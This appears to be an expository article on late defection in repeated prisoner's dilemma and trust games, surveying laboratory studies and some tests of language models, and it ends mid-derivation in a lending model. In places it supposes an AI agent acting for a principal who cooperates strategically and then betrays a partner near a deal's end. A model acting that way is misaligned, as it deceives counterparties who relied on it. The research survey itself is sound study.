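# Late defection in long cooperative relationships, and what AI agents should do about it

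## Why a known last round threatens cooperation

Late defection is a breach of cooperation near the end of a relationship in which both sides had cooperated until then. A tenant who has always paid on time skips the last month's rent. An online shop with years of good reviews takes a final batch of orders and closes without filling them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied the pattern for decades, mostly through simple games that two people play over many rounds. Researchers now have large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) play the same games. Part of the interest is practical. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes such models negotiating contracts, buying supplies and resolving disputes on behalf of people and firms. A model used this way is a language-model agent, and the person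 or firm it acts for is its principal.

In this literature, cooperating means taking the action that is best for both partners together, and defecting means taking the action that gains at the partner's expense. A round is one decision by each partner, and a match (many papers say "supergame") is the whole series of rounds with one partner. Late defection is a betrayal when the defector had led the partner to rely on the cooperation.

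### The prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story about two prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the scores below, the player's points come first and the partner's second.

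| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters are T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. Many authors also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that partners cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

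If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, she gets 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating. Defecting earns her more in both cases, and she only needs to know her own payoffs to see this. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

These numbers are now nearly standard in AI research. Affonso tested 25 models with them in ten-round matches, and *Skill Issue* (2026) combined them with an exchange of messages before each decision. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used them over fifteen rounds in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

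### Three rounds, worked out from the end

Now the same two partners play three rounds, and both know there will be three. Backward induction means working out the best action in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Nothing comes after round 3, so the partners face the one-round game again. Both defect, for 1 point each, whatever happened before. In round 2, both can foresee this. Nothing they do in round 2 will change round 3, so they can add the same 1 point to every outcome. Defecting then gives 6 points instead of 4 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In round 1 they add 2 points to every outcome, and defecting gives 7 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2. They therefore defect in all three rounds and finish with 3 points each. Cooperating in every round would have given them 9 each.

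This argument is much stronger for round 3 than for the earlier rounds. Defecting in the last round earns a player more points against any partner. Defecting earlier earns her more only if she expects her partner to defect soon anyway, and he will do so only if he has reasoned the same way about her. The next table shows how much her best choice depends on that expectation. Each player follows a threshold strategy, cooperating until a round fixed in advance and defecting from then on. After any defection, both defect for the rest of the match. The entries are the player's total points, with the best reply to each kind of partner in bold.

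| Player plans to defect from | Partner: never | Partner: round 3 | Partner: round 2 | Partner: round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| round 3 | **11** | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| round 2 | 9 | **9** | 5 | 2 |
| round 1 | 7 | 7 | **7** | **3** |

A player whose partner will never defect first earns the most by cooperating for two rounds and defecting in the third. She then gets 11 points and her partner gets 6, while defecting from the start would get her only 7. A player has reason to move her defection up to round 2 only if she expects her partner to defect in round 3, and to round 1 only if she expects her partner to defect in round 2. Economists call this shift towards earlier defection unravelling. In laboratory experiments, defection usually moves only part of the way back to the first round.

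In a match of a hundred rounds, the argument takes ninety-nine such steps, and there are good reasons to doubt it. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, objected that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several more objections. A player who sees a slight chance that her partner is not a strict defector may do well to cooperate, and economists later built this possibility into a model of selfish players who imitate cooperators. The philosopher Rabinowicz and others objected that the argument requires players to keep expecting a defection in the next round even after the partner has cooperated for many rounds. Defecting a round earlier also gains little. Two partners who both plan to defect only in round 100 earn 298 points each, and if one of them defects from round 99 instead, that player earns 300. If players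 ignore differences of that size, cooperation until the last few rounds is stable.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) drops the assumption that a player can treat the last round separately. The paper starts from the grim rule, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Each player has a single probability of following this rule that applies in every round, so a player who becomes slightly more inclined to defect at the end also becomes more inclined to defect at the beginning. Full cooperation in a match of H rounds is an equilibrium if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). At the standard payoffs, three rounds are just enough, because both sides of the inequality equal 4.

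A player with a small chance of defecting in every round can gain 2 extra points in each of the three rounds, or 6 in total. Defecting in round 1 also spoils two later rounds of cooperation, defecting in round 2 spoils one, and defecting in round 3 spoils none. Each spoiled round loses the player 2 points, so the possible losses also total 6.

So the earlier steps of the unravelling depend on how players reason, and they don't follow under a different but coherent assumption. Making that assumption about a partner is risky, though, because some players do treat the last round differently. In Affonso's matches, Google's Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten.

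Backward induction also requires both partners to know the number of rounds in advance. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their first release on this point. They had compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of universal defection, although the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total. When the number of rounds is fixed but not announced, cooperation in round fifteen is not a failure to reason backwards.

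### When chance decides the end

Suppose instead that after each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. No round is certain to be the last, so the induction has no known last round to start from.

Take a partner who follows the grim rule, which is the harshest punishment available. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

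T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At the standard payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player who defects gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every round that follows. At δ = 0.5, one more round follows on average, so the gain and the loss cancel. At δ = 0.9, nine more rounds follow on average, so the defector loses an average of 18 points to gain 2. In a known last round, defecting still gains 2 points but loses none, because no rounds follow. A selfish partner considers only the rounds still to come, so even ten years of past cooperation give such a partner no reason to cooperate in the last round.

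When δ is constant, round 40 looks the same as round 1, so a player who benefits from cooperating at the start has no reason to defect later. People do not quite behave this way. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), 100 students each played 24 matches against a computer program that they knew followed the grim rule. The payoffs were different, but the threshold was again 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, broadly in line with the theory. But some students cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the match was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping".

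Language models can also misjudge how long a game will last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a Gemini model in matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round. The model argued for cooperation because it expected four rounds on average, but the correct figure is one and a third. With a 25% chance of another round (δ = 0.25), a player facing the grim rule can expect 4 points from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting at once. An agent may therefore look trustworthy because it miscalculated.

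Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By their seventh match, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough to support cooperation, compared with 14% when it was not. One reason more people don't cooperate is that they can't be sure their partner will. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to follow the grim rule or always defect, Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula raises the threshold for δ at the standard payoffs from 0.5 to 0.6.

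Outside the laboratory, δ rarely stays constant. It may fall as a project nears completion or a customer starts to look elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with observing that backward induction then needs no announced last round. If both partners know in advance that δ will fall and stay low, they can work out the round from which defection is the better choice and reason backward from there. The encyclopedia describes it as implausible that a shopkeeper and a customer could compute that day, let alone expect each other to reach the same answer. This objection probably has less force for two software agents that can read the same contract and renewal clause.

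### Two kinds of cooperator

A conditional cooperator cooperates for as long as its partner does, including in the last round. A strategic cooperator cooperates only to earn better treatment in later rounds. If each plays a ten-round match with a partner who always cooperates, and the strategic player waits until the last round to defect, their records are identical for the first nine rounds.

A player who cooperates only for future gain can look just like a conditional cooperator until the last round, when their partner can no longer use what their choice reveals. Even that choice can mislead, because a conditional cooperator who expects their partner to defect in the last round may defect too.

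*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) separates the two kinds of cooperation. In its main treatment, 30 pairs of players in Tilburg played a repeated game in which one player moved first and the other responded. Before learning whether a round was the last, the second mover had to fix a response for each of four cases, depending on whether the match continued or ended and whether the first mover had cooperated or defected. Strategic and non-strategic cooperators differ only in how they respond to cooperation in the last round, when strategic cooperators defect. Fear that the partner will defect cannot explain a refusal to cooperate in that case, because the response applies only if the partner has already cooperated.

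Of the second movers' plans, 33% returned cooperation only while the match continued, 6% returned it in the last round too, and 44% defected in every case. Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, call returning cooperation only when there is a future "instrumental reciprocity". The sample was small, and the matches lasted fewer than three rounds on average. The researchers also set δ at 0.60, just below the threshold of 0.61 for their payoffs, so that players who all knew each other to be selfish would have no reason to cooperate. The percentages may well differ in a long business relationship. But because instrumental plans outnumbered plans that returned cooperation to the end by more than five to one, a clean record is weak evidence of how a partner will act in the last round.

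### When one side pays first

In most commercial relationships, one side acts first. The buyer pays and then the seller ships, or the lender lends and then the borrower repays. David Hume described the problem this creates in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first must rely on the other's gratitude the next day, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

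A simple version of the trust game illustrates this. The first player has £10 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If he keeps it, she gets nothing. If he sends it, the experimenter triples it to £30, and she can return £20 or nothing. If she returns £20, he ends with £20 and she ends with £10. If she returns nothing, she has £30 and he has nothing. In a single round, a selfish second player keeps the £30, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing.

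When players move in sequence, only the first mover is at risk. A buyer who has paid £500 for goods that the seller has not yet shipped has an exposure of £500, the amount the seller could take by defecting now. The seller already has the money and does not have to guess what the buyer will do. Ghidoni and Suetens point out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that moving in sequence removes this uncertainty for the second mover but does not change the condition for mutual cooperation when the end is random. The same formula therefore applies, using the second mover's payoffs. In the trust game she gains £20 once by keeping everything and loses £10 in each later round, so cooperation requires δ to be at least 20/30, or two thirds. In a last round that both players know about, she has no future business to lose, so the first mover depends entirely on her being a conditional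 cooperator.

An AI agent can be on either side of such a deal. If it pays or delivers first, it must decide how to deal with a partner who may defect late, and how much to risk as the end approaches. If it moves second, when its principal already has the other side's money, the question is whether the agent itself will defect late, and what in its training or instructions would cause that.

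## Two laboratory studies of how people learn to defect before the end

Two studies tracked how players change with practice in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Backward induction implies that a player who knows which round is last should defect from the start, however much practice she has had. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 matches of ten rounds each. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one, because the evidence on whether cooperation falls with experience was still inconclusive. Players in both studies knew the number of rounds and expected a new partner after every match, so they had little reason to cooperate in one match for the sake of the next.

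### Learning to cooperate, then to defect

The participants in Selten and Stoecker's study were first-year economics or business students at the University of Bielefeld. Each sat alone in a room and gave decisions over an intercom. They chose between a high price, which meant cooperating, and a low price, which meant defecting. If both chose the high price, each earned 60 pfennigs (0.60 German marks). If both chose the low price, each earned 10 pfennigs. If only one chose the low price, that player earned 145 pfennigs and the partner lost 50. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation paid each player 6 marks, and ten rounds of mutual defection paid each 1 mark. A player who defected only in round 10 against a steady cooperator earned 6.85 marks.

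The students first had to learn to cooperate. Selten and Stoecker counted the pairs in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, after the first defection, both defected in every remaining round. They also included pairs that cooperated in all ten rounds. Only 3 of the 18 pairs qualified in match 5, but 16 did in match 13 and all 18 did in match 24.

The students learned to defect early only afterwards. In match 13, students in three of the six groups still planned, on average, to defect in round 10 or slightly later, with a plan never to defect counted as round 11. From then on, the planned round moved earlier in every group. The overall average fell from round 9.2 in match 13 to round 7.4 in match 25, so the typical student still meant to cooperate for six rounds out of ten. Selten and Stoecker saw this order of learning as a problem for the idea that fully rational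 players cooperate for a while out of calculation, because such players would show the mature pattern in their first match.

These averages describe intentions, which are hard to observe. If a student defected first, or in the same round as her partner, her plan was clear from her play. In 198 of 621 cases, the partner defected first, so the student's play didn't show her plan. Students had to write down a reason for every decision, and in 84 of the 198 cases the plan was clear from those reasons. Selten and Stoecker estimated the other 114 plans from what the student had expected and how she had played before.

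In their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Embrey and colleagues object that this measure rests partly on inference and covers a set of students that changed from match to match, so the average could have fallen because different students were counted. The changing set of students does not explain much of the decline. In four of the six groups, every pair counted in every match from 13 to 25, and the averages in those groups still fell by 1.2 to 2.1 rounds.

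The researchers also tried to make the students believe that 26 people took part in each session and that nobody would meet the same partner twice. Each session actually had 12 participants, whom the researchers had split into two closed groups of six. Over the 25 matches, each student played five times against each of the other five in the group. When one student did not show up for a second session, an experimenter took the student's place and followed the grim rule.

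Because the students did not know this, they could not build a reputation on purpose. But the six people in each group kept learning from one another, and the groups came to differ in when they planned to defect. In match 25 the average plan was to defect from round 5.5 in one group and from round 9.0 in another, although both had the same payoffs and instructions. The experiment therefore provides closer to six independent observations than 35. It also suggests that a small, closed set of trading partners could develop its own habit about when to stop cooperating, which an outsider could not work out from the payoffs.

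### A learning model with three parameters

To explain the drift, Selten and Stoecker modeled each student as having a planned round of first defection, k, and three probabilities of changing k after a match.

| What happened in the match | Change of plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The partner defected before the student had planned to | one round earlier | α |
| Both defected first in the same round | one round earlier | β |
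| The student defected before the partner | one round later | γ |

Otherwise the plan stays the same. γ does not apply to a student who plans to defect in round 10 and defects first, because she has nothing to correct.

For one of the real students, the researchers estimated α = 0.50, β = 0.30 and γ = 0.25. If a student with these values plans to defect in round 9 but her partner defects in round 8, her next plan is round 8 or round 9 with equal probability, or 8.5 on average. Her partner never saw how long she would have gone on cooperating, so he may wonder whether he could have waited. If he has the same three values, he moves from round 8 to round 9 with probability 0.25, which makes his average plan 8.25. Their two plans added up to 17 before the match and add up to 16.75 on average afterwards. Unravelling is slow in this model because each betrayal can lead the victim to defect sooner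 but the betrayer to defect later.

The student's step is also smaller than hindsight would justify. Over rounds 7 to 10 she earned 30 pfennigs. She would have earned 90 by defecting in round 8, together with her partner, or 175 by defecting in round 7, ahead of him. Selten and Stoecker limited the model to steps of one round because they had too few observations to estimate larger ones. Some students did take larger steps. Between the last two matches, one went from never defecting to defecting in round 6.

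Over the last 13 matches, 14 of the 35 students changed their plans only in ways that the model allows, and nine more departed from it only by moving more than one round at a time. Seven students moved once in the wrong direction, and one did not learn to cooperate until match 21. The remaining four never changed their plans. Three of them never intended to defect and wrote that they cooperated to the end on principle, which makes them conditional cooperators. These three were about 9% of the students, not far from the 6% of plans in Reuben and Suetens's experiment to return cooperation even in the last round.

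To test the model, the researchers estimated the three probabilities from the first 20 matches and used them to forecast which students in a group would move their plans most over the last five. In the five groups where they could do this, the forecast and actual rankings had correlations of 0.46 to 0.96, three of them statistically significant. This is reasonable support for the model, given that each group had six people.

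It is less clear whether the drift would ever reach round 1. In a closed group that follows the model exactly, it must. Players move their planned defection later only after defecting before someone else, so nobody can plan to defect later than the latest plan already in the group, and that latest plan will eventually move earlier. For a very large population of identical players, Selten and Stoecker calculated a sharp tipping point. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.6, nearly all plans settle in the last three rounds if α is 0.449 and in the first three if α is 0.450. No real population is that uniform, and Selten and Stoecker suspected that a few moves in the "wrong" direction could sustain cooperation in a closed group too. They left open whether it would disappear.

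### Four versions of the same game

Selten and Stoecker used one set of payoffs and one match length. Embrey and colleagues wanted to know how both affect the timing of defection. They first obtained the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants and matches of two to ten rounds. They could not answer the question with these data, because most of the experiments used only one version of the game and few let people play many matches.

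They then ran their own experiment with 212 undergraduates at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches of one of four versions, which had either four or eight rounds and either "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. The researchers converted the payoffs from points into dollars.

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 51 each | 51 each |
| Both defect | 39 each | 39 each |
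| Defector against a cooperator | 63 | 87 |
| Cooperator against a defector | 22 | 5 |

In both games, mutual cooperation is worth 12 points more per round than mutual defection. The difficult game has a larger temptation to defect and a larger loss for a player who cooperates while her partner defects.

With practice, students in all four versions moved towards threshold strategies, in which a player plans to defect from round m (the threshold) if nobody has defected before. A threshold of 1 means always defecting, and a threshold beyond the last round is the grim rule.

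As in the three-round example, the best reply to a partner with threshold m is a threshold of m − 1. Suppose that the partner in an eight-round easy match will defect from round 7. Over rounds 5 to 8, a player then earns

- 180 points if she defects from round 5,
- 192 if she defects from round 6,
- 180 if she defects from round 7, together with her partner,
- 163 if she waits until round 8.

If she defects one round before he does, she gets the temptation payoff once (T instead of R). Defecting two rounds before him still earns her T only once, and she loses a round of mutual cooperation (P instead of R). If she defects later than he does, she gets the sucker's payoff. The same comparison holds for every m above 1, but players in the experiment could only guess each other's thresholds.

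People learn threshold strategies as they play more matches. In the easy eight-round version, 57% of play was consistent with some threshold strategy in the first match and 89% in the last. Across the five earlier experiments, the share rose from 52% to 79%. In early matches, many players defected, went back to cooperating and defected again, which no threshold strategy permits.

### How confident a player must be to start cooperating

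A player who cooperates in round 1 risks meeting someone who always defects. Embrey and colleagues measured how much confidence in the partner this takes. They supposed that there are only two kinds of player, those who follow the grim rule and those who always defect. Their statistic is the probability of meeting the first kind at which both plans earn the same on average:

ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g)

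Here H is the number of rounds. The temptation g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − P). The loss ℓ is how much less a cooperator gets when the partner defects than under mutual defection, (P − S)/(R − P). Dividing by R − P expresses both as multiples of the gain per round from mutual cooperation. Economists call the statistic the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. A high value means only a very trusting player would start by cooperating.

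The formula comes from four total payoffs, counting each round of mutual defection as 0 and each round of mutual cooperation as 1. Two players who follow the grim rule earn H each. A player who always defects against the grim rule earns 1 + g, all in round 1, while the player following the grim rule loses ℓ in that round and nothing afterwards. Two players who always defect earn 0 each. If p is the probability that the partner follows the grim rule, following the grim rule and always defecting have the same expected payoff when pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g). Solving for p gives the statistic.

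In the easy game, g = 12/12 = 1 and ℓ = 17/12 = 1.42. In the difficult game, g = 36/12 = 3 and ℓ = 34/12 = 2.83. The 2017 working paper prints g = 2.5 for the difficult game in one place, but this must be an error, because the researchers chose the payoffs to give two of the four versions the same value, which requires g = 3.

| Version | Calculation | Statistic | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
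|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 2.83 / (3 + 2.83 − 3) | 1.00 | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 2.83 / (7 + 2.83 − 3) | 0.41 | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 1.42 / (3 + 1.42 − 1) | 0.41 | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 1.42 / (7 + 1.42 − 1) | 0.19 | 88.2% | 3.0% |

The cooperation rates are averages over matches 16 to 30. First-round cooperation follows the statistic closely. In the difficult four-round version, a player who is certain that her partner follows the grim rule earns 204 points whether she follows it too or always defects. If she has any doubt, always defecting is the better plan, and four out of five experienced players defected in the first round. In the easy eight-round version, a 19% chance of a cooperative partner is enough to make cooperating the better plan, and almost nine out of ten players began by cooperating.

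The two versions in the middle test the old explanation that people cooperate more in longer matches because they cannot reason backwards through many rounds. Eight rounds need seven backward steps and four rounds need three, so on this account the difficult eight-round version should have produced more cooperation than the easy four-round one. In the first 15 matches, cooperation rates were nearly identical, at 49.3% and 49.0%. Embrey and colleagues conclude that longer matches increase cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Each added round brings another chance to earn 51 instead of 39, while a player who follows the grim rule can still suffer the sucker's payoff only once.

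That conclusion is plausible but not certain. In the later matches the longer version was ahead by 12 percentage points. The gap was not statistically significant, but with only three sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers' analysis of first-round choices in the five earlier experiments is consistent with their conclusion, though. Once they added the statistic to that analysis, the number of rounds had little effect of its own.

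The statistic doesn't predict cooperation in the last round, which ended up between 3% and 4% in all four versions. It compares only two plans, and both earn less against the grim rule than defecting only in the last round would.

### Why earlier experiments seemed to disagree

Selten and Stoecker found that experienced players defect earlier. Other researchers found the reverse, including Andreoni and Miller (1993). In their ten-round matches, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first match to round 5.5 in the last. The payoffs in the two games are too similar to explain this contrast. In the notation above, Selten and Stoecker's game has g = 1.7 and ℓ = 1.2, and Andreoni and Miller's has g = 1.67 and ℓ = 1.33. The statistic is about 0.14 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

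The researchers differed in how they counted. Selten and Stoecker followed only matches in which the partners had cooperated for at least four rounds in a row. An average over all pairs also includes the many beginners who defect in round 1 or 2, and such early defections become rarer with practice.

Embrey and colleagues illustrate the effect with a player who always means to cooperate for four rounds and defect from round 5, but at first carries out her plan only 60% of the time. If that rate applies in each round, her first defection comes before round 3 on average, even against a partner who keeps cooperating. Once she stops slipping, it comes in round 5, more than two rounds later, even though her plan is no more cooperative than before.

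Both movements appear in the easy eight-round version. Across all pairs, the average first defection moved from round 3.7 in the first match to round 5.1 in the thirtieth. Among pairs in which both players cooperated in round 1, the average moved earlier. Excluding pairs that failed at the very start, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier with every ten matches.

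An experiment's result can therefore depend on how many matches it includes. In the same version, the overall cooperation rate was 48% in match 1, 61% in match 8 and 52% in match 30. Researchers who stopped after eight matches would have reported that cooperation grows with experience. None of the five earlier experiments ran more than 20 matches with the same payoffs and length, and one ran only two.

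### How far the unravelling goes

Thirty matches were too few to show where the process ends, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each student and used these models to simulate up to 1,000 matches. In each model, a player holds expectations about which strategies her partners use, updates them after every match, and usually picks a strategy that she expects to earn a lot.

In three of the four simulated versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, but cooperation became limited to the early rounds. By match 1,000, it was 20% in round 4 and 9% in round 5. In the last few laboratory matches, cooperation had held up for four or five rounds before it dropped. Almost a thousand more matches in the simulation therefore moved the collapse only a round or two earlier, although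 it was still slowly shifting when the simulation stopped.

The researchers also put the simulated students from the easy eight-round version into the difficult one, and cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches. Simulated students from the difficult version kept much more of their cooperation when they got the easy payoffs. So the payoffs caused the difference in cooperation, and it was not simply that the two groups learned in different ways.

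These long-run figures deserve some caution. For the eight-round versions, the researchers fitted 15 parameters to at most 240 decisions by each student, then projected the result more than thirty times further than the data reached. They acknowledge that cooperation might level off above zero, as it mostly did within the first week of an experiment that ran over twenty weekdays.

A follow-up study helps explain why the process is so slow. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. One of their two groups played the same easy eight-round game. These players expected that cooperation might break down at the end. Even after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round 8 below 60%. But players whose partners had cooperated until then foresaw only about 60% of the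 drop in cooperation between rounds 6 and 7.

That small error was enough to slow the unravelling. The most common plan was to defect from round 7, while the best plan against the actual mix of players was to defect from round 6. For 80% of players, acting on their own expectations meant cooperating longer than was most profitable. But defecting from round 7 earned 97% as much as the best plan, on a scale where mutual defection counts as zero, so players had only a weak reason to change.

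### When cooperation collapses early

The difficult payoffs speed up the collapse because they change how much a player loses by guessing wrong. A player in an eight-round match might think her partner will either start defecting in round 7 or never defect first, with equal chances. Over the last three rounds, she can expect the following totals.

| She defects from | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
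| round 6 | 141 | 165 |
| round 7 | 141 | 153 |
| round 8 | 138.5 | 142 |

In the easy game, the round in which she defects hardly affects her score, so she may as well repeat whatever she did in the last match. In the difficult game, she loses 11 or 12 points for each round she delays. Embrey and colleagues found the same contrast when they calculated what each plan would have earned against the students in their experiment. In the easy eight-round version, expected earnings were nearly the same across plans. In the difficult one, always defecting was the best plan in both the first match and the last.

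Their new experiment raised temptation and loss together, so it cannot separate their effects. One of the earlier experiments, by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, can isolate the effect of temptation. In it, 30 people played eight-round matches at four sets of payoffs. With a small loss from betrayal (ℓ = 0.67), raising temptation (g) from 0.67 to 1.33 moved the average first defection in the last match from round 6.1 to round 4.4. The basin-of-attraction statistic hardly changes between these two games, from 0.10 to 0.11. It is a good guide to whether cooperation starts, but temptation also helps predict how long it lasts. With a large loss (ℓ = 4), cooperation broke down early at both levels of temptation, in round 3.7 when g was 2 and in round 3.5 when it was 4.

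Across the five earlier experiments taken together, increasing the temptation by one round's gain from cooperation lowered the chance of first-round cooperation by about 4 percentage points. Increasing the loss by the same amount lowered it by about 2 points, and each extra round in the match raised it by about 3. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few studies, and in a stricter test none of the three was statistically significant on its own.

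In the easy eight-round version, a practised partner was safer than a beginner at the start of a match and more dangerous near its end. First-round cooperation rose from 57% in the first match to 88% in the thirtieth, while last-round cooperation fell from 26% in the first match to an average of 3% over the second half of the session. As the students learned, the most profitable round to start defecting moved from round 7 or 8 to round 5 or 6. If this carries over to business, a firm that has completed dozens of fixed-term contracts may be a very reliable supplier for most of the term but a risky one near the end. Players learn to defect early by seeing many matches end, which a long history with a single partner does not provide.

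The kind of experience also matters. In *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025), people played both ordinary matches with separate rounds and matches in continuous time, where a player can respond to a defection almost at once. Those who played in continuous time first cooperated more in the ordinary matches. Playing the ordinary matches first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time.

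## Selfish partners who behave well until late

Selten and Stoecker explained late defection as the result of trial and error, but an earlier explanation treats it as a deliberate plan. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a selfish player who can reason back from the last round should still cooperate for most of a long match if his partner believes there is even a small chance that he is a true conditional cooperator. He gains by keeping that belief in place, and he defects once too few rounds remain for it to benefit him much.

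### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In the main version of the model, one player thinks that with probability q the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means he cooperates in the first round and then copies her move from the previous round. Otherwise he is as selfish as she is. He knows which type he is.

If mutual defection again counts as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1, then at the standard payoffs a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −0.5.

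Suppose he is selfish. If he defects after she has cooperated, she learns that he is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Both then know that they are both selfish and when the game will end, so they defect in every remaining round and earn nothing more. He can therefore earn at most 2 points by defecting.

Imitating tit-for-tat brings him more if enough rounds remain. With n rounds left, she has the option of cooperating until he defects and defecting from then on. That earns her n points if he really plays tit-for-tat and loses her at most half a point if he does not, so she can expect at least qn − 0.5. Whatever she actually does must be at least as good for her. And a player who copies her moves one round late never finishes more than 2.5 points behind her. From these facts, and by assuming the worst for him at each step, Kreps and colleagues get a minimum for what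 he can expect if he cooperates now. At the standard payoffs it is q(n − 2) − 4, which exceeds 2 when

n > 2 + 6/q.

If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a tit-for-tat player, he should imitate one for as long as more than 62 rounds remain. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the match, so he imitates for at least the first 38 rounds out of 100, or the first 938 out of 1,000.

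The true number of uncooperative rounds is probably much smaller, because the proof uses loose bounds at every step. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which she is certain that he plays tit-for-tat. Their formula still allows for defection in any of the last ten rounds, although she would have reason to defect only in the last one.

This works even if nobody is fooled. Suppose she knows that he is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He still imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her, and she pretends to be deceived because she earns more that way. Cooperation survives until near the end as long as his selfishness is not common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

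The result depends on why a good partner cooperates. In a second version of the model, players are not bound to a rule, but each thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. They can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect throughout, because even two players who enjoy mutual cooperation will defect if each expects the other to. If one player is known to be selfish, defection throughout is the only equilibrium. That player will certainly defect in the last round, so even a partner who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn.

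### Lending, worked back from the last loan

The 62-round bound doesn't help with matches of eight or ten rounds, but a lending game gives exact answers. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used one in which a single borrower may receive up to eight loans. In each round a lender decides whether to lend, and if the lender does, the borrower decides whether to repay. An honest borrower prefers to repay, even in the last round. A selfish borrower has the payoffs below, which *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt, 1994) gives in the experiment's currency.

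| | No loan | Loan repaid | Loan in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 | 40 | −100 |
| Selfish borrower | 10 | 60 | 150 |

A lender who expects repayment with probability r gets 40r − 100(1 − r) on average from lending and 10 from refusing. He should lend if r is at least b = 110/140, or about 0.79.

In the last round only an honest borrower repays, so to lend, the lender must be at least 79% sure that the borrower is honest. Suppose that in the round before, the lender's probability p that the borrower is honest is below 0.79. If selfish borrowers always repaid in this round, repayment would reveal nothing. The last lender would still put the probability at p and refuse to lend, so a selfish borrower would do better to default. If selfish borrowers always defaulted, repayment would prove honesty and secure the last loan. A selfish borrower would then prefer to repay, since 60 now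 and 150 later is more than 150 now and 10 later.

The only stable outcome is that she sometimes repays and sometimes defaults. She must repay with the probability s that raises the last lender's belief after a repayment to exactly b:

p / (p + (1 − p)s) = b.

He would certainly lend if his belief were any higher and certainly refuse if it were any lower, and in either case she would no longer be willing to mix.

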